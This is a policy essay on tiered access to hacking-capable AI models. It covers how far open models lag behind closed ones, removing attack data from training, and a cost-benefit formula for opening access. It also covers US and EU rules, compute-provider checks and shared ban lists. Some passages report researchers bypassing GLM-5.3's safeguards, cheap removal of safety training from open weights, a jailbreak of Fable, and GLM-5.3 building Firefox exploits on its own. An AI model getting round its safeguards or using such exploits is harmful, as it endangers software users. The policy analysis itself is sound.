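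AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeated the comparison in December on three new networks with stronger security. Open and closed models had both become much more capable, but the lag between them was again about five months, since Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November.

A restriction can therefore still keep the newest abilities from unvetted users. When Kimi caught up with Mythos 5, Anthropic's vetted users were moving on to Mythos 5.2. This helps only against attackers who need the newest model.

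### Can a developer make an open model less useful to attackers?

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, because it didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

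| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. So a developer can deliberately release a weaker open substitute. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Attackers can also choose between open models, and DeepSeek's scored highest on this test, so Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to them by at most 4.8 points. It would have lowered that score further if DeepSeek had done the same.

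Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. According to AISI, people who have a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily. If the knowledge is missing, they have to find it and teach it to the model.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This graduated access could last only until the weights were public.

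Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They used simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. Anthropic published this work and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### What did defenders do with the head start?

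Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August. Fasano and colleagues say both models can build complete exploits on their own. The partners therefore had less than five months before anyone could download a comparable model.

Their lead over users of other closed models was probably shorter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview in 3. A difference of one run could easily be luck. Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, and that some early comparisons had missed this because both models were close to the maximum score. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards and nobody could download it, so attackers would have found it a worse substitute than GLM-5.3.

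By early June, the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity. The company's June announcement doesn't give the number the partners had fixed, so it is hard to tell how much safer their software was when GLM-5.3 arrived.

According to Anthropic, models like Mythos find software flaws so quickly that the bottleneck is now verifying them, telling the maintainers and releasing patches. Many partners were also using the model to write patches, but someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real and that the patch doesn't break anything. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

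A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before it ships the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the code change and attack everyone who still has the old version. Security researchers call the time between publication and delivery the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 exploited the patch gap on its own. It produced a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

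When defenders publish thousands of fixes, each one also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and an open model can now follow these clues cheaply. A company that opens a cyber access level to more defenders would get more benefit from it if maintainers also shortened the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and reaching users.

### When is a level worth opening?

The effect of a substitute is easier to see in a simple calculation. A company should open an access level if:

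Honest users' total benefit > m × q × u × H

Here m is the number of malicious applicants, and q is the chance that the company approves one of them. H is the harm a successful attack would do. The uplift, u, is how much the access level raises an attacker's chance of success compared with the best alternative.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and one is malicious. All figures here are invented, and a clean record would reduce the risk only slightly. The company approves 90 percent of the 9,999 honest applicants, who each gain $2,000, for a total benefit of about $18 million. It has a 10 percent chance of approving the attacker, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of harm.

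| Best alternative | Attacker's chance with the alternative | Attacker's chance with the access level | u | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable open model | 1% | 6% | 0.05 | $50 million |
| A good open model | 5% | 6% | 0.01 | $10 million |

Without the open model, the company should keep the level closed, because the expected harm of $50 million exceeds the $18 million benefit. With the open model, the expected harm falls to $10 million, so the company should open the level. The decision changes when u is 0.018.

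The open model has raised the expected harm from this attacker, without any access to the restricted level, from $100 million (1 percent of $10 billion) to $500 million. The company's restriction matters less because the attacker can already do most of what the restriction was meant to prevent.

Honest users can also download the open model, so approval is worth less to them. Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester who can't get penetration-testing access at either company, might use it for all his work. Suppose the open model already provides $1,600 of each user's $2,000 benefit. The restricted level then adds only $400 per user, or about $3.6 million. This is less than the $10 million of expected harm, so the company should keep the level closed after all. Opening it would be justified only if each approved user gained at least $1,111 more than they would from the open model.

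The objection also supports opening a level to vetted users more often than it supports dropping the checks. If the company approved everyone, q would be 1, and the expected harm with the open model available would rise from $10 million to $100 million, while the extra honest users would gain only $2 million. Dropping the checks would be worthwhile only if u were below about 0.0002, although this ignores the money the checks cost and the privacy users lose.

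In practice, u is very hard to estimate, because a benchmark shows how many tasks two models can solve, but an attacker also needs a target, a way in and a way to profit. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic criminals rarely need new flaws, because they can still break in through ones that are years old. For them, u may be close to zero even without an open model. It would be higher for a group attacking a bank that installs every patch.

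### Has restricting access prevented any attacks?

None of this is direct evidence that tiered access has prevented an attack. The lag measurements show what models can do, and the Glasswing figure counts flaws. Fixing a flaw may have prevented an attack, but attackers might never have found the flaw. The statistics also don't include criminals who give up after failing a company's checks.

The release of GLM-5.3, which made a model similar to Mythos available to everyone, came closest to testing whether restricting access reduces harm. If the restrictions on Mythos had been preventing many more attacks, those attacks should have started after the release. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release. Lambert had concluded that if Mythos had leaked in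 April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

Researchers then disclosed critical flaws in several widely used tools, including GitLab, where many companies keep their code. People in the industry called this period "Black October". Lambert still largely defends the original argument, but is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may understate the disruption ahead.

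Both observations are hard to interpret. The quiet September could mean that the restriction was never necessary, or that five months of preparation worked. Attackers may also have needed time to learn how to use the model, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet. Defenders using AI to find flaws would also produce a rush of disclosures like October's, so the rush doesn't show that attackers were responsible.

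A better test would be to check whether Glasswing's first partners, who joined in April, suffered fewer serious breaches in the following months than similar organisations that joined in June. But the groups joined only two months apart, and Anthropic didn't choose them at random. AI companies could also ask investigators which models attackers used, and whether any of the attackers had first applied to a trusted-access programme and been rejected.

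### Why biology needs a separate answer

Open models seem to be close behind in biology as well, but the evidence is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones. The evaluation doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

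A head start is harder to use in biology than in software. Once Mozilla ships a fix, the old exploit stops working on every computer that installs the update. A vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before millions of people can get it.

Governments can use the time before open models catch up to strengthen other barriers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help against an attacker using any model, including an open one. But the new American screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027. If open models stay a few months behind restricted ones, they will reach today's level in biology before then.

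A restriction in biology, however, can be worth keeping even if the substitute is quite good. Suppose a pandemic would do $1 trillion of harm and the other figures are the same as in the first calculation. The company should then open the level only if u is below 0.00018, a hundredth of the threshold for the cyberattack. If u is 0.05 without an open model, a model that provides 90 percent of the uplift reduces it to 0.005. That is low enough to open the cyber level but almost 28 times the biology threshold.

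This argument doesn't apply to questions that an open model answers just as well. For those, u is zero, so a refusal delays the virologist without stopping the attacker. To identify these questions, a company would have to give its model and the best open ones the same biology tasks, and repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model came out.

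## Who decides the levels, and under what rules?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves who gets which access level, under terms they can change. The US government now helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest level, and in June 2026 a government letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Neither American nor EU law sets out what a person must prove to use a dangerous capability.

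### Terms the company can rewrite

Anthropic writes the criteria for its Cyber Verification Program, judges the evidence and can withdraw access for policy violations "in our sole discretion". OpenAI keeps similar powers. Anthropic doesn't promise approved users notice or outside review in its published rules.

The rules also change quickly. In late October, Anthropic listed five factors that might keep an organisation out:

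- its main business
- whether Anthropic could verify it
- the risk, where it operates, that someone could divert the capability or compel access
- how much it worked for military, intelligence or police customers
- the level it wanted

By early December the list had disappeared, although the rules still carried an October date. Anthropic may well still apply all five. But a firm that sells forensic tools to the police could no longer learn from the rules why it might be refused, as it could have in October. Over the same weeks, the wording on removal became more favorable to users. The October version set no conditions for withdrawing access, while the December version mentions policy violations.

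Companies need some discretion, because a new model or jailbreak can quickly change what is dangerous. But Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, worries that companies become gatekeepers for strategically important technology when their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public's interests.

### Washington starts choosing users

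The White House tried to influence who got Mythos before it had any written rules on the subject. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relays reports that it objected to an expansion to about 120 organisations in total because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and called its talks with the government collaborative. On 2 June Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion, so the government had either dropped its objection or failed to stop the company.

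President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the same day. The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the framework, the developer and the government would select those partners together.

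The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. Its section on new models ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps: developers can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The framework might have addressed some of these gaps, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers,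 who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Organisations that want to become trusted partners can't look up how the government chooses them.

Anthropic's rules give the government a role only in Specialized Access. They don't name the agency or cover disagreements between it and Anthropic about an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

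### Nineteen days in June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

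| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Organisations that Anthropic had approved | Anthropic |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| From 26 June | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff | Commerce Department |
| From 1 July | Anthropic's approved users again | Anthropic, after Commerce lifted the controls |

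The trigger was a jailbreak of Fable that Amazon had reported to officials. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right.

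A jailbreak of Fable would at worst have given strangers something that approved Mythos users already had. Taking Mythos away from those users did not fix that problem. The government may have had a separate worry about Mythos, since it reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. But the order treated vetted foreign defenders the same as strangers. It covered cyber defenders from America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

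In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". DW reported that there were more than 100. For the next four days, the government chose the users. Commerce then lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable, as Bove (2026) reported on 1 July. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane, a law firm, points out that his letter gives no criteria for doing so, and that customers had no notice or say at any stage.

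It isn't clear that the law allowed any of this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in three published opinions, the department had taken the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. Harvard Law Review finds that existing rules don't favour the government, although Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation by using it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued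 to overturn the order.

### Is it a licensing system?

Conner had already argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework was voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the government forced two models off the market. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. In July, the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion as Conner.

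OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it complied while objecting that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). Refusing would have been very risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

"Licensing" is, if anything, a generous word for this, because an ordinary licence has published conditions and usually some way to challenge a refusal. Conner imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while turning down the Democratic one. No published rule would prevent this, though there is no evidence that anything like it has happened.

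Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government should have the power to restrict AI models, but they object to how it used that power. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### What EU law requires

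The EU's AI Act lets companies decide who can use their models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't require them to vet users. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, appeared in July 2025. It lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, alongside others such as filters and trained refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, but signatories can choose other measures if these reduce the risk enough.

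Neither the Act nor the code therefore requires a trusted-access programme, but enforcement could indirectly push developers towards one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and a developer facing that prospect might offer vetted access as a compromise.

The code does commit companies to opening access for one group, independent evaluators. They should get free access to the most capable versions of a model, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

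### Checking whoever rents the chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes putting the check earlier in the supply chain. Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which already record chip-hours for billing. Once a customer's chip-hours passed a threshold, the cloud company would have to verify the customer, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The company could do this without reading the customer's data. It could also stop the service at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

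Egan and Heim designed the scheme for people who train powerful models and explicitly excluded those who only use them. It might expose a company secretly building a rival to Mythos, but it would miss a criminal with a Claude account or someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. MAIAM cites a case in which researchers undid a large model's safety training for under $200. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 American order required developers to report.

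In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those who trained large models. It was still a proposal a year later, when Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and it doesn't appear to have become final since.

### Levels set by a public body

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking the decision away from developers. National AI safety institutes would assign each system to a tier, and an international standards body would publish the criteria and the evidence required.

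| Tier | Meant for | Who gets access | Can the public download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2, Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
| 3, Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | No |

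The institute would give a system four ratings, for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record together. The highest rating would set the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by selling it to schools.

Published criteria would be a clear improvement on a secret framework, but MAIAM's tiers are too broad for today's models. A system moves towards Tier 3 if it works for long periods with authority to act on a user's behalf, as ordinary programming agents already do. A strict reading of MAIAM could take these agents away from everyone outside a vetted organisation, including Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester. Anthropic and OpenAI can instead keep a model generally available and restrict only its dangerous uses. MAIAM also concedes that some developers will publish powerful models regardless, so it would need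 governments to coordinate across borders.

### One check for everyone?

Companies could check users separately or accept a shared credential, whoever sets the rules. Approval currently rarely transfers. Even within Anthropic, it doesn't transfer between a customer's Claude account and its Claude Console account, because these count as separate organisations.

Suppose three companies offer similar models, and 10,000 honest people and 100 attackers apply to all three. Each check wrongly rejects 10.5 percent of the honest people, the rate for the best product in the US government's study, and wrongly approves 10 percent of the attackers, a figure invented for this example.

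| | Three independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers approved somewhere | 27 | 10 |
| Honest people rejected everywhere | About 12 | 1,050 |

The shared check keeps out 17 more attackers but shuts out more than a thousand honest people. Each attacker it approves also gets into all three companies. The real difference would be smaller, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona and their mistakes probably overlap.

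Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of removed users for biological design tools. Such a list would make bans harder to escape, but it has the same problem. If each of three companies wrongly removes 1 percent of honest users a year, an honest person who uses all three has a one-in-a-million chance of losing access to all of them under separate lists, and a 3 percent chance under a shared one (1 − 0.99³). If such a list had existed in August, Daybreak users might also have lost access at other companies because of OpenAI's verification fault.

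British banks already share a list like this through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. A member can add someone only with evidence strong enough to take to the police, and most entries last six years. Other members are supposed to investigate before refusing a listed person, who can complain to an independent ombudsman. People on the list still often struggle to open an account.

AI companies could share some information about a user without sharing their overall decision about access. One identity check could serve every company, since a user's identity is the same everywhere, but each company would judge for itself whether the user needs access. Companies could limit a shared list to confirmed, deliberate misuse and give each entry a reason and an expiry date.

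Antitrust law is another obstacle. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what cloud companies may tell each other about risky customers. A shared list needs such guidance even more, because rivals who agree not to serve someone may be organising an illegal boycott. They could also use the list against a startup that competes with all of them. EU law also restricts fully automated decisions about people. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and a shared trust score could fall under the same rule.

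### Who answers for a bad approval?

If an approved tester robs a hospital, the tester is the obvious person to prosecute, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise such cases. It is much less clear whether the company that approved the tester owes the hospital anything. Reddie says current policy leaves open who is responsible for controlling access and how much diligence is required. AI companies have no legal duty equivalent to banks' duty to check their customers.

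Making companies liable for every bad approval would encourage them to reject anyone slightly unusual, as banks have done. A better rule would protect companies from liability if they followed a published standard, provided the standard also limited wrongful refusals.

Independent audits could show whether a company met it. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Reuters reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, and that minimum standards for the controls are due by the end of January 2027. It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine decisions about users. If they do, they should sample refusals as well as approvals, because a company could pass an audit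 of approvals alone by turning almost everyone away.
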